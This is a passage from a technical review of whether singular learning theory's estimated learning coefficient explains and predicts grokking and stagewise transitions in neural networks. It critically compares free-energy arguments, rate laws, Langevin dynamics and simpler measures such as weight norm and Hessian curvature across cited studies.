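If λ̂ changed well before a network generalised, it could give early warning without test data. The curves give some support for this. Cullen and colleagues report that λ̂ peaked before the generalisation transition, and in the curves of Bereska and colleagues, λ̂ was already falling when the features consolidated. In Van Wingerden's plot, however, λ̂ moves together with the test loss.

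These observations can all be true because test loss and test accuracy don't change at the same time. The loss falls as soon as the network gives the correct answer more probability, but accuracy rises only when the correct answer becomes the most probable one, so the loss can start to fall while most answers are still wrong. Cullen and colleagues compare the peak with the rise in accuracy, but they also write that λ̂ "closely mirrors" the validation loss. On this evidence, λ̂ changes before accuracy about as early as the test loss does, with no clear sign that it changes any earlier.

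Averaging over seeds makes it hard to detect whether one quantity changes slightly before another. If each of 100 networks generalises abruptly but at a different step, the average accuracy climbs gradually, and so does the average of any other quantity that changes at the same moment. A gap between two such averages could come from a few early or late runs. Showing that one quantity leads the other would require aligning each run at its own transition and measuring the gap within each run.

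Even if λ̂ really does peak before a transition, that is not yet a forecast, because a peak is visible only after λ̂ has fallen from it, and by then the transition may have begun. A forecast needs a rule fixed in advance, such as a given fall from the highest value so far, and tested on new runs. How long a transition takes is a separate question. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tried to answer it using free energy differences, but the result in the superposition model was inconclusive.

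### Why λ̂ rises in one system and falls in the other

Singular learning theory is compatible with both a rise and a fall in λ̂, but not with every combination of changes in loss and λ. According to the free energy formula, these changes limit whether the free energies of two phases can cross as n grows. The possible combinations are as follows.

| Loss in the new phase | λ in the new phase | Can the posterior switch to it as n grows? | Possible example |
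|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Yes | Polygons in the superposition model |
| Equal | Lower | Only if the constant favours the old phase | Grokking, judged by training loss |
| Lower | Lower | Only if the constant favours the old phase | Grokking, judged by loss on the whole table |
| Equal | Higher | Never | None known |

The superposition model becomes more complex as it becomes more accurate, whereas a network learning modular addition can become more accurate and less complex at the same time. The direction in which λ̂ changes therefore depends on the task. SLT predicts this direction only once someone has calculated or measured L and λ for both phases. For the polygons, Chen and colleagues calculated these values in a few cases. For modular addition, comparing the counts p² and p gives the direction before any training.

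Grokking fits the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis less well. Chen and colleagues say the main obstacle to having an antecedent is λ failing to increase, and in grokking λ̂ decreases. The constant term probably doesn't supply an antecedent, because the prior also seems to favour the generalising solution. The antecedent would have to come from the memorising solution growing more complex with each training entry. The earlier rough estimates put the resulting crossing at a training set of between a tenth and a quarter of the table. Nobody has sampled the posterior of such a network to check whether the crossing exists.

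The last row of the table describes the clearest way the hypothesis could fail. When two phases have equal loss, the one with higher λ loses posterior weight relative to the other as n grows, whatever the constants are. A run that moved from one plateau to another at the same loss and a higher λ would therefore have no Bayesian antecedent. The curves of Cullen and colleagues resemble this case in that λ̂ rises to its peak while training accuracy is flat. They aren't a counterexample, because training loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches its ceiling, and λ̂ rises gradually at points that may not be minima. Settling the question would require comparing λ̂ at two real plateaus with equal training loss and the same sampler settings.

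Other results complicate a simple account of either system. In contrast to the rise in the superposition model, *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports that λ̂ fell by a factor of 3.3 at the main transition of a version with unequal feature importance and a different optimiser. In a side experiment on fitting a sine wave, Lakkapragada found that a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower λ̂ than a simple linear model that generalised. He writes that SLT would predict this because the wide network is so singular, but in discussions of grokking, people cite SLT to argue that the generalising solution should have the lower λ̂.

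The two rankings don't formally contradict each other, because Lakkapragada compared two different models, while SLT's account of transitions compares two regions of one model. But it is easy to find an SLT explanation for either outcome after seeing it, so a prediction about direction has to specify the model, the two phases and the data before anyone measures λ̂.

### Small transformers and reinforcement learning

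Researchers have since used the same method on systems whose phases nobody can list. According to Cullen and colleagues, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked λ̂ through the training of small language models in *Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers* (2025). They compared changes in the curve with the appearance of linguistic abilities, and used the curves to judge when particular circuits begin to form. They used λ̂ to divide training into stages, then looked for what the model learned in each. They had no calculated L or λ for any stage, so the number and order of stages were not known in advance.

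*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* comes closer to a prediction. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than correct answers. The paper replaces the loss with the regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's. Each sample is a whole episode of the agent's behaviour, and the posterior weight of a parameter setting is proportional to exp(−n · regret) times the prior. Because episodes come from earlier versions of the agent, the regret estimate reweights each one by how likely the current policy is to produce it. The paper proves a free energy formula for this posterior, in which λ measures the geometry of the regret.

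From the formula, the paper derives the expectation that training should go from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. It then trains an agent to find a piece of cheese in a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training went through three stages:

1. The agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
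2. It heads for the top-left region by a fixed route and passes through the cheese if it can.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

Regret rapidly dropped and λ̂ rapidly rose between stages, as in the superposition model. The first policy is simple because it ignores the position of the cheese, and it still succeeds fairly often because the cheese is so often in the corner.

The prediction came before the experiment, which makes it a better test than a curve explained afterwards. However, the result depends partly on the task. The formula gives an order from simple to complex only if better policies are more complex, and in grokking the better solutions are simpler. The condition is plausible in the grid, since a policy that reacts to the cheese has to use information that the corner-seeking policy can ignore. A grid task in which the best policy was also the simplest would be more informative,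 because the staircases should then stop moving in opposite directions.

Reinforcement learning also makes training steps correspond more closely to samples. The number of episodes an agent has seen grows as it trains, whereas n stayed fixed in the superposition experiments. The match is still incomplete because the agent in the grid learns from episodes produced by its current policy, while the posterior at a given n depends on all n episodes.

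## Tests of when a transition happens

Predicting when a transition happens during training requires a rule that converts free energies into waiting times. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* takes such a rule from chemistry and tests it on both modular addition and the toy model of superposition. The rule fit the modular addition results weakly. In the superposition model, even the direction of the effect depended on the method used to detect transitions.

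### A rate law borrowed from chemistry

In 1889 the chemist Svante Arrhenius described reaction rates as depending exponentially on an energy divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada applies the same form to training. Let i be the iteration at which a network has memorised its training set, and j the iteration at which it has grokked. The hypothesis is that the wait r = j − i follows

r ∝ exp(β · ΔF)

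Here ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two moments, and β is an effective inverse temperature, a constant that stands for the learning rate, batch size and similar settings. A plot of log r against ΔF should then be a straight line.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on a random 40% of the addition table modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. For each of the 168, he estimated λ̂ before and after grokking and calculated ΔF. He then fitted a line to log r against ΔF. The slope was negative, which he calls consistent with the hypothesis, but R² was low, so the line explained little of the variation in log r.

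The published definitions don't settle whether a negative slope is the right result. The paper defines ΔF as F_i − F_j and states that it is negative, but if grokking lowers the free energy, F_i is larger than F_j and ΔF is positive. The stated hypothesis is that the wait grows exponentially with the size of the decrease. With ΔF as defined, that would give a positive slope, and a negative one would mean that larger decreases come with shorter waits. If the plot uses F_j − F_i instead, a negative slope agrees with the hypothesis, but the formula then needs a negative β.

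### The runs that never grokked

The analysis leaves out the 332 networks that did not grok before training stopped. These networks had the longest waits, so excluding them removes much of the effect the test was meant to detect.

Averaging the wait only over runs that grok can hide large differences in the true wait. Suppose that a network that has memorised its training set has the same small chance of grokking at every step. For a third of the runs to grok before training ends, the true average wait must be about 2.4 times the length of a run, but the average among the runs that do grok is only 0.47 of a run. If the transition were ten times slower, only 4% of the runs would grok, and their average wait would be 0.50 of a run. A tenfold difference in the true wait would therefore appear as a difference of about 6% among the runs that grok. The share of runs that grok would show the difference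 far better.

Survival analysis keeps unfinished cases by recording that the wait exceeded a certain length. Runs that never grokked could be treated the same way, but they have no generalising network from which to estimate ΔF, so its value would have to come from the generalising networks in other runs.

Measurement error is another problem. With 1,124 training entries, log n is about 7, so an error of 1 in λ̂ shifts the free energy by 7 units. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates at p = 53 varied by up to about 10% around a value near 420, or roughly 300 units of free energy. The log of the wait, log r, varies much less. Lakkapragada saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, so the longest measurable wait is 99 times the shortest, a difference of 4.6 in log r. If ΔF also varied by hundreds of units in his runs, β would have to be on the order of 0.01 to fit. Because β is a free constant, the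 test could fail only on the sign of the slope or on the scatter, not on the slope's size. Random error in ΔF also flattens a fitted line, so a low R² doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

His formula for the free energy also leaves out the constant c, and with it the prior's contribution to ΔF, which may vary from run to run.

### Waiting times between polygons

Lakkapragada trained 60 toy superposition networks for 4,500 iterations. A run can pass through several transitions. To find them, he smoothed the loss curve over about ten steps and counted a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease over training. He then compared the free energy change between consecutive transitions with the time between them. The fitted line sloped upwards, but a cruder rule without smoothing gave a downward slope. He calls the experiment inconclusive.

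The waiting times fell into three clusters, which he attributes to the detection rule and to the small size of the model. The clusters also suggest a problem with fitting one straight line to all the transitions, which assumes that moves between different pairs of solutions differ only in ΔF. But a move from one square to another follows a different path than a move from a square to a pentagon, and the lengths of those paths could explain the waiting times without free energy.

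A cleaner test would use one pair of solutions and change ΔF by changing the number of samples. The pentagon and the 5⁺-gon would suit this, since SGD moves from the first to the second and Chen and colleagues' formula gives both free energies. The 5⁺-gon's free energy is about 6 units higher than the pentagon's at 500 samples and about 22 units lower at 5,000. If the wait before a transition depends on ΔF, it should differ greatly between the two sample sizes. If SGD just follows the gradient of the average loss, which hardly changes once there are a few hundred samples, the wait should be about the same.

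### Free energy differences and barriers

The energy in Arrhenius's law is the activation energy, the height of the barrier between the starting materials and the products. Hydrogen and oxygen release a lot of energy when they turn into water, yet a mixture of them can sit unchanged for years until a spark carries some of the molecules over the barrier. The energy difference between the starting materials and the products sets the ratio of the forward rate to the backward rate, and therefore how the molecules divide between the two states in the long run. It doesn't determine either rate on its own.

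The same holds for a system that moves downhill with some random noise. Its average time to escape from a basin grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. If two transitions have the same ΔF but barriers of 5 and 10 times the noise strength, the one with the higher barrier takes about 150 times as long. Lakkapragada did not measure barriers, and he lists a method for estimating them as future work.

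Even if the barrier were known, λ would not determine the time scale, because λ does not depend on the units of the parameters. Replacing the loss w² with (0.01w)² makes the interval with loss below ε 100 times longer, but its length is still proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is still 1/2. The slope at each w becomes 10,000 times smaller, so gradient descent at the same learning rate takes 10,000 times as long. A theory of timing therefore has to include quantities that SLT leaves out by design.

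### When training behaves like posterior sampling

Free energies would say something about training if training were a way of sampling the posterior. Langevin dynamics, the method behind the λ̂ estimates, is such a way if its noise is equally strong in every direction. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, write out the correspondence. With noise temperature T and weight decay k, the probability of finding the network at w eventually becomes proportional to

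exp(−loss/T − k|w|²/2T)

where the loss is the sum of squared errors. This is a Bayesian posterior in which the data have noise of variance T/2 and the prior on each weight is Gaussian with variance T/k. Weight decay acts as the prior, and the noise decides how heavily the data count against it.

SGD's noise instead comes from the random choice of batches, so its strength and direction depend on the current weights. Where a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears. A network that has memorised its training set is close to such a point, so the noise that would make SGD resemble a sampler is weakest during the long plateau before grokking.

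The correspondence also holds only after the process has had time to settle. With any noise, Langevin dynamics eventually leaves every basin, but without noise it can stay in one forever. Lavie and colleagues point out that training forever and then reducing the noise to zero gives the Bayesian answer, whereas removing the noise first and then training forever leaves the network in whatever basin it fell into. A network can therefore remain in a phase that the posterior disfavours, as SGD did when it stayed at pentagons in the superposition model.

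### Drifting along a flat valley

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a case in which the process does not have to cross barriers. The process starts at a point of zero loss, with a learning rate so small that it can barely leave the set of such points. Larsson divides this set according to λ and the multiplicity m, and argues that the process drifts from parts with higher λ to parts with lower λ, and from lower to higher m when λ is equal. It ends in the simplest part that it can reach along a continuous path of zero loss.

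The loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the centre, it rises like y² around the horizontal axis, so λ is 1/2 there, and like x⁴ around the vertical axis, where λ is 1/4. A process that starts on the horizontal axis jitters up and down. The loss is flatter in y nearer the centre, which gives the process more room to jitter and on average pushes it inwards. At distance x from the centre, the push has strength 2/x, where 2 is the ratio of the two λ values. When the process reaches the centre, it moves onto the vertical axis and stays there.

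This equation also gives the average time to reach the centre from distance x, which is x²/(2(a − 1)) when the ratio a of the λ values is greater than 1. In Larsson's scaling, one unit of time is 1/η² training steps, where η is the learning rate, so the average wait is 5,000 steps for x = 1, a = 2 and η = 0.01. So λ affects timing here, but the wait grows with the square of the distance, whereas under Arrhenius's law it would grow exponentially with the height of a barrier. When the two λ values are equal, as for the loss w₁²w₂², the process is still certain to reach the centre, but the average wait is infinite because a few runs take extremely long.

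Larsson describes the likely limiting motion but does not prove that the process converges to it. He assumes noise of equal strength in all directions and a real-analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. He also works with the training loss on a fixed dataset, while the free energy formula takes λ from the population loss, and he lists connecting the two as an open problem.

Grokking fits this picture better than the toy models of superposition do. Memorising and generalising solutions have nearly equal training loss, so a network could drift from one to the other if a path of near-zero loss connects them, and the delay would be the time spent drifting. The polygons in the superposition models have different losses, and training lowers the loss when it moves between them. Larsson cites Chen and colleagues among the evidence that training moves to simpler solutions at similar loss, but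 in their experiments the loss fell and λ̂ rose.

### Transitions in the amount of data

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a Bayesian transition without using λ. It treats grokking as a change in the posterior as the sample size, noise or network width varies. The paper reduces the posterior of each hidden neuron to one number, its overlap with the pattern to be learned. At first the only likely value is zero. At a critical point a second value, far from zero, becomes equally likely, and some neurons switch to it while others remain at zero. The network therefore passes through a mixed state, as steam does when droplets form in it. In the superposition model, by contrast, the whole network switches from one polygon to another.

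In one of their models the target function has a linear part and a cubic part. The location of the transition depends on a single combination of the settings:

u = n² · a / (v² · d · N)

Here n is the number of samples, v the noise variance, d the input dimension, N the width, and a is N times the prior variance of each output weight. For the chosen target, the theory puts the critical value at u ≈ 30.2. With n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and a = 8/700, u reaches 30.2 when v is 0.18, so the theory predicts that the posterior changes at that noise level. The inputs to this prediction come from the definition of the model. In the experiment, 200 networks were trained by Langevin dynamics at various noise levels, and a sharp transition developed at around v = 0.18 as the networks were scaled up.

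For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically with p = 401 and compared the resulting weights with published solutions, but did not train networks of their own. The mixed state starts at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error falls by 30% in between. They added an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights to make the problem solvable.

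The theory doesn't predict when during training a transition happens, because it describes only the equilibrium that the networks reach at the end. The calculation also replaces the training set with the full data distribution, which by the paper's own account removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory does predict whether a network learns useful features as data or noise varies. The paper justifies the connection to ordinary grokking partly by noting that networks often change in similar ways with training time and with dataset size.

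Lavie and colleagues apply a related method to attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in a sequence uses information from every other. Their one-layer network has to output the previous token at each position. In the theory, the network can attend equally to all positions or attend to the right one. With standard softmax attention, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one, the favoured pattern should switch abruptly from the first to the second at a critical number of training sequences. This number grows roughly like L log²L with the sequence length L. For L = 25 and a vocabulary of five tokens, the theory predicts the switch at about 300 sequences, and the loss of the trained networks dropped there.

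They checked this with Adam, a common variant of SGD, and with Langevin sampling, training ten networks for each number of sequences. The two methods are not fully independent, because every Langevin run started where Adam had stopped. The starting point doesn't affect the final distribution if the sampler runs for long enough, but if Adam has already found the best basin, a short run that stays there will also agree with the theory.

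Some Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss. In networks with linear attention, a simplified version without softmax, the loss curves formed two groups, and Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that reached the lower loss. Selecting runs by loss rather than by agreement with the theory is reasonable for checking a claim about the posterior, but it leaves out the runs that would show how far training departs from the posterior.

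With softmax attention, all runs reached the best solution, although the theory has two separate minima in this case. The barrier in the simplified description did not stop Adam, which moves through the full space of weights and can go around it. Waiting times estimated from that barrier would have included delays that did not occur.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the jump comes without warning and that this may limit how well people can monitor emerging capabilities. Their evidence comes from separate networks, each trained on a different amount of data, so it does not show that a single network gives no warning during training.

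### Theories that predict the delay

Other researchers derive the delay directly from the equations of gradient descent. Their models are much simpler than a transformer, but they predict the transition time, or a distribution of times, before training begins.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove bounds for ridge regression, which fits a linear model with weight decay. The model has more parameters than training samples, so the data constrain only some directions in parameter space, and gradient descent fits these quickly. In the other directions the training loss is flat, so only weight decay shrinks the random starting weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηk at each step, where η is the learning rate and k the weight decay. Until they shrink, they make predictions on new data inaccurate. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing therefore grows in proportion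 to 1/k.

In the main experiment, with 100 samples, 1,000 parameters, η = 1 and k = 0.0001, the bound implies that the test loss cannot fall below 0.01 before about 12,000 steps. For typical random inputs, the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps. Reducing k tenfold raises the lower bound to about 120,000 steps. Measured times varied with weight decay, sample size and starting scale as the bound predicts. Xu and colleagues found the same dependencies in a ReLU network with both layers trained, but only qualitatively.

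It is hard to explain grokking by the learning coefficient λ in this example. The training loss is quadratic in 100 directions and flat in all the others, so λ is 50 at every perfect fit, whether or not it generalises. The network therefore groks without any change in λ. The free energies of the two kinds of solution differ only in the constant term, through the prior that weight decay represents. Xu and colleagues describe the change as one from a badly specified prior to a well-specified one.

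Weight decay can also have the opposite effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a classifier with one core feature, of small scale s, that determines the label exactly, and many nuisance features unrelated to the label. The network first fits the training labels through chance correlations with the nuisance features. The core feature's contribution, a product of two weights, then grows along an S-shaped curve at a rate of about 2sq, where q is the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features cannot fit.

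With 400 samples and 360 nuisance features, q is about 0.1, and the core contribution must reach 0.83 of its full value for 95% test accuracy. If it starts at 0.01 and s is 0.01, the formula gives about 3,100 units of training time without weight decay. Weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens this to about 3,900, and at 0.001 the formula implies that the network never reaches the target. Gning and Dohmatob checked the formulas by drawing finite datasets and solving the training equations numerically. The observed times agreed with the predictions, and the network did not reach the target at 0.001. Reducing s tenfold makes the wait ten times longer but leaves λ unchanged, because s only rescales the two weights.

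Neither theory has random jumps over barriers, yet waits can still vary from run to run. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, calculate that variation exactly. In their simplest model, the inputs are numbers. Positive examples lie above a value g, negative ones lie below −g, and the model learns a threshold between them. The threshold starts too high and moves towards the mean of the training inputs. Training error reaches zero when it passes below the lowest positive training example, and test error reaches zero when it passes below g. Without regularisation, the wait between the two events is

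ln((g + x − μ)/(g − μ))

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and x is the distance from g to the lowest positive training example. With g = 0.1 and x = 0.1, the wait is 1.1 time units for μ = 0.05 and 4.6 for μ = 0.099. If μ is above 0.1, the threshold stops before it reaches g and the model never groks.

The training sample alone determines how long a run takes to grok, and the same formula covers runs that never do. With two examples per class and g = 0.1, the probability of drawing a sample that leads to grokking is about 20%. A penalty of strength 0.1 on the absolute value of the threshold raises this to 37%, while a penalty of the same strength on its square raises it only to 21%. This kind of calculation would make use of the 332 networks that Lakkapragada left out, since it predicts both how many runs grok and how long they take. It also shows that a spread of waiting times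 is not in itself evidence for barrier crossing.

Žunkovič and Ilievski extended the model to higher dimensions and compared its predictions with networks that learned a cellular automaton, a rule that updates each cell in a row from its neighbours. In both the calculations and the experiments, the penalty on absolute size made grokking more likely and faster. They call grokking a second-order phase transition because the test error falls continuously to zero during training. The first-order transition of Rubin and colleagues is a different event, which occurs in the posterior.

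*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides the training of a two-layer network on modular addition into three stages. The output layer first fits the data using random hidden features. Each hidden neuron then learns a feature on its own, and finally the neurons interact to learn the missing features. In the second stage, each neuron climbs an energy function whose peaks are single frequencies. When weight decay is small, the signal driving this climb settles at a level proportional to it, which explains why training can stall without weight decay. With p = 71 and 40% of the addition table used for training, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with none.

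The theorem that Tian tests most thoroughly predicts how much data is needed rather than when a transition happens. The useful peaks survive if the training set has at least on the order of p log p entries. For p = 127, that is about 615 of 16,129 entries, up to an unspecified constant factor. In experiments with 20 random seeds per setting, the fraction of the table needed to generalise fell with p as predicted, for prime and composite p and for several other kinds of table. The p log p rate is lower than the p^(5/3) that Mohamadi and colleagues proved for their networks, and only a factor of log p above the rough Bayesian estimate, which is proportional to p.

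Near the boundary, the learning rate can decide whether the network generalises. With p = 127 and 20% of the table used for training, Tian found that Adam reached generalising solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but non-generalising ones at 0.005. The generalising solutions were local maxima of the energy function that training increases for each neuron, and their energy was much lower than that of the non-generalising solutions.

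## Simpler measures and rival explanations

λ̂ falls when a network groks, but so do several quantities that are much cheaper to compute. Other researchers explain grokking by weight decay, and stepwise learning by the slopes of the loss surface, without using a posterior at all. Estimating λ is worth the cost only where it gives an answer that these alternatives don't.

### Weight norm

After van Wingerden posted his plot of λ̂ following the test loss, a reader asked how well "unprincipled metrics" such as the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) would do in its place. Another reader, Experience Machine, repeated the experiment with almost the same training settings, but used half of the table and full batches to make grokking faster and more consistent. In a few runs, the weight norm followed the test loss much as λ̂ had. Experience Machine wasn't surprised, and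 expected many different metrics to capture the training of such a small model.

Van Wingerden made his own plot, which looked very similar, and concluded that λ̂ and the weight norm "measure basically the same thing in this setup", though he added that they don't always do so. Another reply gave the example of a transformer trained to do linear regression in context (working out a linear rule from examples in its input), where λ̂ falls while the weight norm rises in the later stages of training.

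Theory gives no general reason for λ and the weight norm to agree. λ multiplies log n in the free energy, while the weight norm enters only through the constant term, and only if the prior is Gaussian. In a network with two weights a and b and the loss (ab − 1)², the settings a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½ compute the same function and both have λ = ½, but their squared norms are 2 and 4.25. Weight decay moves the network along the curve ab = 1 towards a = b = 1, where the norm is smallest. Late in a run with weight decay, the norm is therefore close to the minimum the function requires, which may be why the norm works so well in grokking.

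One participant in the discussion said people often asked whether SLT explains grokking, and that the only answer available was an unsatisfying "there's probably something there". Another replied that "a simple story about the regularization" seemed enough to explain the training dynamics, and guessed that SLT would add nothing that simpler arguments couldn't, but admitted to not having thought about the question enough.

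### Curvature

Cullen and colleagues compared λ̂ with the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions. They estimated it by multiplying the Hessian by 100 random vectors, which takes much less computation than finding the whole matrix. The trace followed λ̂ closely until the end of grokking. Once training and test accuracy had levelled off, the trace began to rise while λ̂ kept falling. They think weight decay was still simplifying the network at that stage, while the loss became more sharply curved in the directions that mattered.

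The formula given earlier, by which a direction adds ½ · k/(k + γ) to λ̂ (k being nβ times its curvature), shows how this can happen. With Cullen and colleagues' settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 5, suppose that the curvature of one sharp direction rises from 10 to 20, and that of 100 weak ones falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The trace rises by 1, because the sharp direction adds 10 and the weak ones together subtract 9. λ̂ falls by about 16, because the sharp direction's contribution was already close to its maximum of ½, while each weak direction's contribution drops from about 0.19 to 0.03.

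The divergence shows that λ̂ contains information the trace lacks, but it doesn't show that SLT is needed to obtain it. In the quadratic case, λ̂ is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold set by γ. One could make the same count without sampling by computing all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which takes a lot of computation but is possible for a network with tens of thousands of weights. A clear gap between that count and λ̂ would be evidence that λ̂ reflects structure beyond the quadratic approximation.

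Cullen and colleagues also prefer λ because it doesn't change when the same functions are described by different weights. The trace can change: with loss (ab − 1)², it is 4 at a = b = 1 and 8.5 at a = 2, b = ½, although ab = 1 at both points. The estimate λ̂ may also change, because the estimator's pull towards the trained weights depends on distances between weights.

### Cheap spectral measures

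*Dead-Direction Signatures*, from June 2026, proposes replacing the sampler with quantities computed directly from a network's activations and gradients. Its central object is a dead direction, along which the loss becomes so flat at a solution that the ordinary quadratic curvature vanishes. *Dead-Direction Signatures* tracks three quantities at a chosen layer:

- the smallest singular value of the layer's activations, which is near zero when some combination of neurons hardly varies across inputs
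- the smallest positive eigenvalue of the matrix formed from the layer's gradients on individual examples
- the logarithm of the product of that matrix's positive eigenvalues

At one checkpoint of a small network, the sampler took 4,890 milliseconds, the activation measure 38 and the eigenvalues 16.

The study tested λ̂ and the spectral measures on linear networks with one bottleneck, for which λ is known exactly. Across 14 combinations of bottleneck width and task rank, λ ranged from 9 to 25. The rank correlation with the true λ was 0.98 for λ̂ and between 0.89 and 0.98 in absolute value for the spectral measures. But the product of bottleneck width and task rank had a correlation of 0.99. The study acknowledges that the comparison is only a "sanity gate", because any quantity that grows with the size of the problem will pass.

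The study describes a counting test as more demanding. If a network approaches a solution with r dead directions, the logarithm of the product of the eigenvalues should fall r times as fast as it does with one. The measured ratios were 1.96, 3.13 and 3.97 for r = 2, 3 and 4. The study predicted these ratios beforehand, but much of the prediction is arithmetic, because when r eigenvalues shrink at the same rate, the logarithm of their product falls r times as fast as the logarithm of one. The experiment mainly confirms that the eigenvalues shrink at the same rate in deep linear networks.

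The study also shows that λ̂ can be far below the true λ. For linear networks with three weight matrices and 20 inputs and outputs, the exact λ is 200 at every hidden width above 20. λ̂ was between about 4 and 7, and rose by 37% or more as the width grew from 32 to 128. *Dead-Direction Signatures* attributes the rise to the difference between the λ of one solution and that of the whole model. This can't explain the low values, because the model's λ is the lowest among all its perfect solutions, so the λ of any one of them is at least 200. The strong localisation in these runs (γ = 300) is a likelier cause of the low values. With γ = 5, the study's estimates for the 14 bottleneck cases were within 1% of the true λ on average, but it chose that setting by comparing estimates with the known answer.

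The study trained transformers of four widths, from 32 to 256, on modular addition, with 30 random seeds per width, and 101 of the 120 generalised. The spectral measures changed steadily with width, some by many orders of magnitude, whereas the average λ̂ showed no trend (821, 517, 666 and 627). The study presents this as a weakness of λ̂, but if all the networks learned a similar algorithm, a measure that ignores redundant parameters should not change with width, and one that does change may only reflect the size of the network. The four averages also aren't strictly comparable, because the sampler used γ = 1,000 for the two narrower widths and 300 for the others.

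In another set of 30 runs, the study measured the factor by which each quantity changed before, during and after grokking. λ̂ changed about fourfold before the network generalised, but only by 2% in the window around the transition and 5% afterwards. If λ̂ marked the switch from memorising to generalising, it should have changed most during the transition. By contrast, the gradient measure along a dead direction changed by a factor of about 220 during the transition. These factors are ratios of larger to smaller values, so they don't show whether λ̂ rose or fell.

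### The superposition run in which λ̂ fell

In the *Dead-Direction Signatures* superposition run, λ̂ fell from 0.243 to 0.075, which seems to contradict the stepwise rises in λ̂ that Chen and colleagues found. Both models have six features and two hidden dimensions, but the experiments differ in almost everything else.

First, the two studies compare different pairs of points. Chen and colleagues compared successive plateaus, while the other study compared step 0, when the weights were still random, with step 250, just after the main drop in loss. λ isn't defined at a random starting point, because that point isn't a minimum. A random network also has many outputs that respond a little to many inputs, so it can easily look more complex than the first solution training finds. λ̂ could therefore fall at the beginning of a run and then rise from plateau to plateau.

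The losses suggest that step 250 was an early plateau. In this run, importance fell by 15% from each feature to the next, and each feature was active in one in a thousand inputs. If the loss is the weighted sum of the squared errors, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 0.0014, and one that represents only the two most important features has a loss of about 0.00077. The measured loss went from 0.0013 to 0.00082.

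The second difference affects the estimator. In Chen and colleagues' model, each feature is active a sixth of the time. In the other run, nearly all inputs were entirely zero and contributed almost nothing to the gradients, so the loss around a represented feature is more than 100 times flatter there. With nβ = 145 and γ = 1, changing the length of that feature's column contributes 0.49 to λ̂ in Chen and colleagues' model, but at most about 0.14 in the sparser one. With γ = 300, it contributes less than 0.001 in the sparser model.

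Both reported values are below ½, the full contribution of a single ordinary direction. At values this small, λ̂ is a poor count of directions. When k is much smaller than γ, a direction contributes about k/2γ, so λ̂ is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. The fall from 0.243 to 0.075 may therefore reflect only a drop in average curvature.

The published results are not enough to determine how much each difference matters. The study's table of sampler settings has no entry for this run. Its sparsity sweep includes models of the same size as Chen and colleagues', but for that sweep the study reports correlations between spectral measures, not λ̂. Repeating the run with Chen and colleagues' loss and sampler settings, and measuring λ̂ at each plateau, would show whether the contradiction is real. For now, the result does not count against the rising staircases.

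### Weight decay as the cause of grokking

Weight-norm explanations treat the norm as a cause of grokking, not just a measure. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) produced grokking on images, language and molecules by starting networks with very large weights. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) summarises the mechanism, the network memorises quickly, but regularisation takes much longer to shrink the weights to a "Goldilocks zone" in which networks generalise. The delay is the time the weights take to shrink, as in the ridge regression model of Xu and colleagues.

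This explanation is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' long run. Cross-entropy loss is lower when correct answers are more confident, so a network that fits its training data can always reduce the loss further by enlarging its outputs, which it usually does by enlarging its weights. Without weight decay nothing opposes this growth, so any generalisation must happen while the norm rises. *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2023) also reports grokking in a regression task trained by plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights.

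Varma and colleagues compared two circuits, one memorising and one generalising, instead of using the total norm. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. With weight decay, a network that already fits the training data can still lower its loss by moving weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. Their explanation of grokking requires the generalising circuit to be more efficient but slower to learn.

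Varma and colleagues first tested this in a minimal simulation, with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits. Both tables give the right answer on training inputs, but the memorising one gives confident wrong answers on test inputs. The network learns only how strongly to weight each table. Multiplying a table's weight by w multiplies its parameter norm by w^(1/κ), where κ stands for the number of layers. The generalising table has the smaller norm but learns more slowly. Its weight began to grow noticeably at around step 2,500, and it then replaced the memorising table. When they made the generalising table the less efficient one, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned equally fast, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

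The simulation's optimum can be worked out by hand. Let P_G and P_M be the norms of the generalising and memorising tables at weight 1. If the tables use separate parameters, their squared norms add, and the network has to minimise

w_G^(2/κ) · P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) · P_M²

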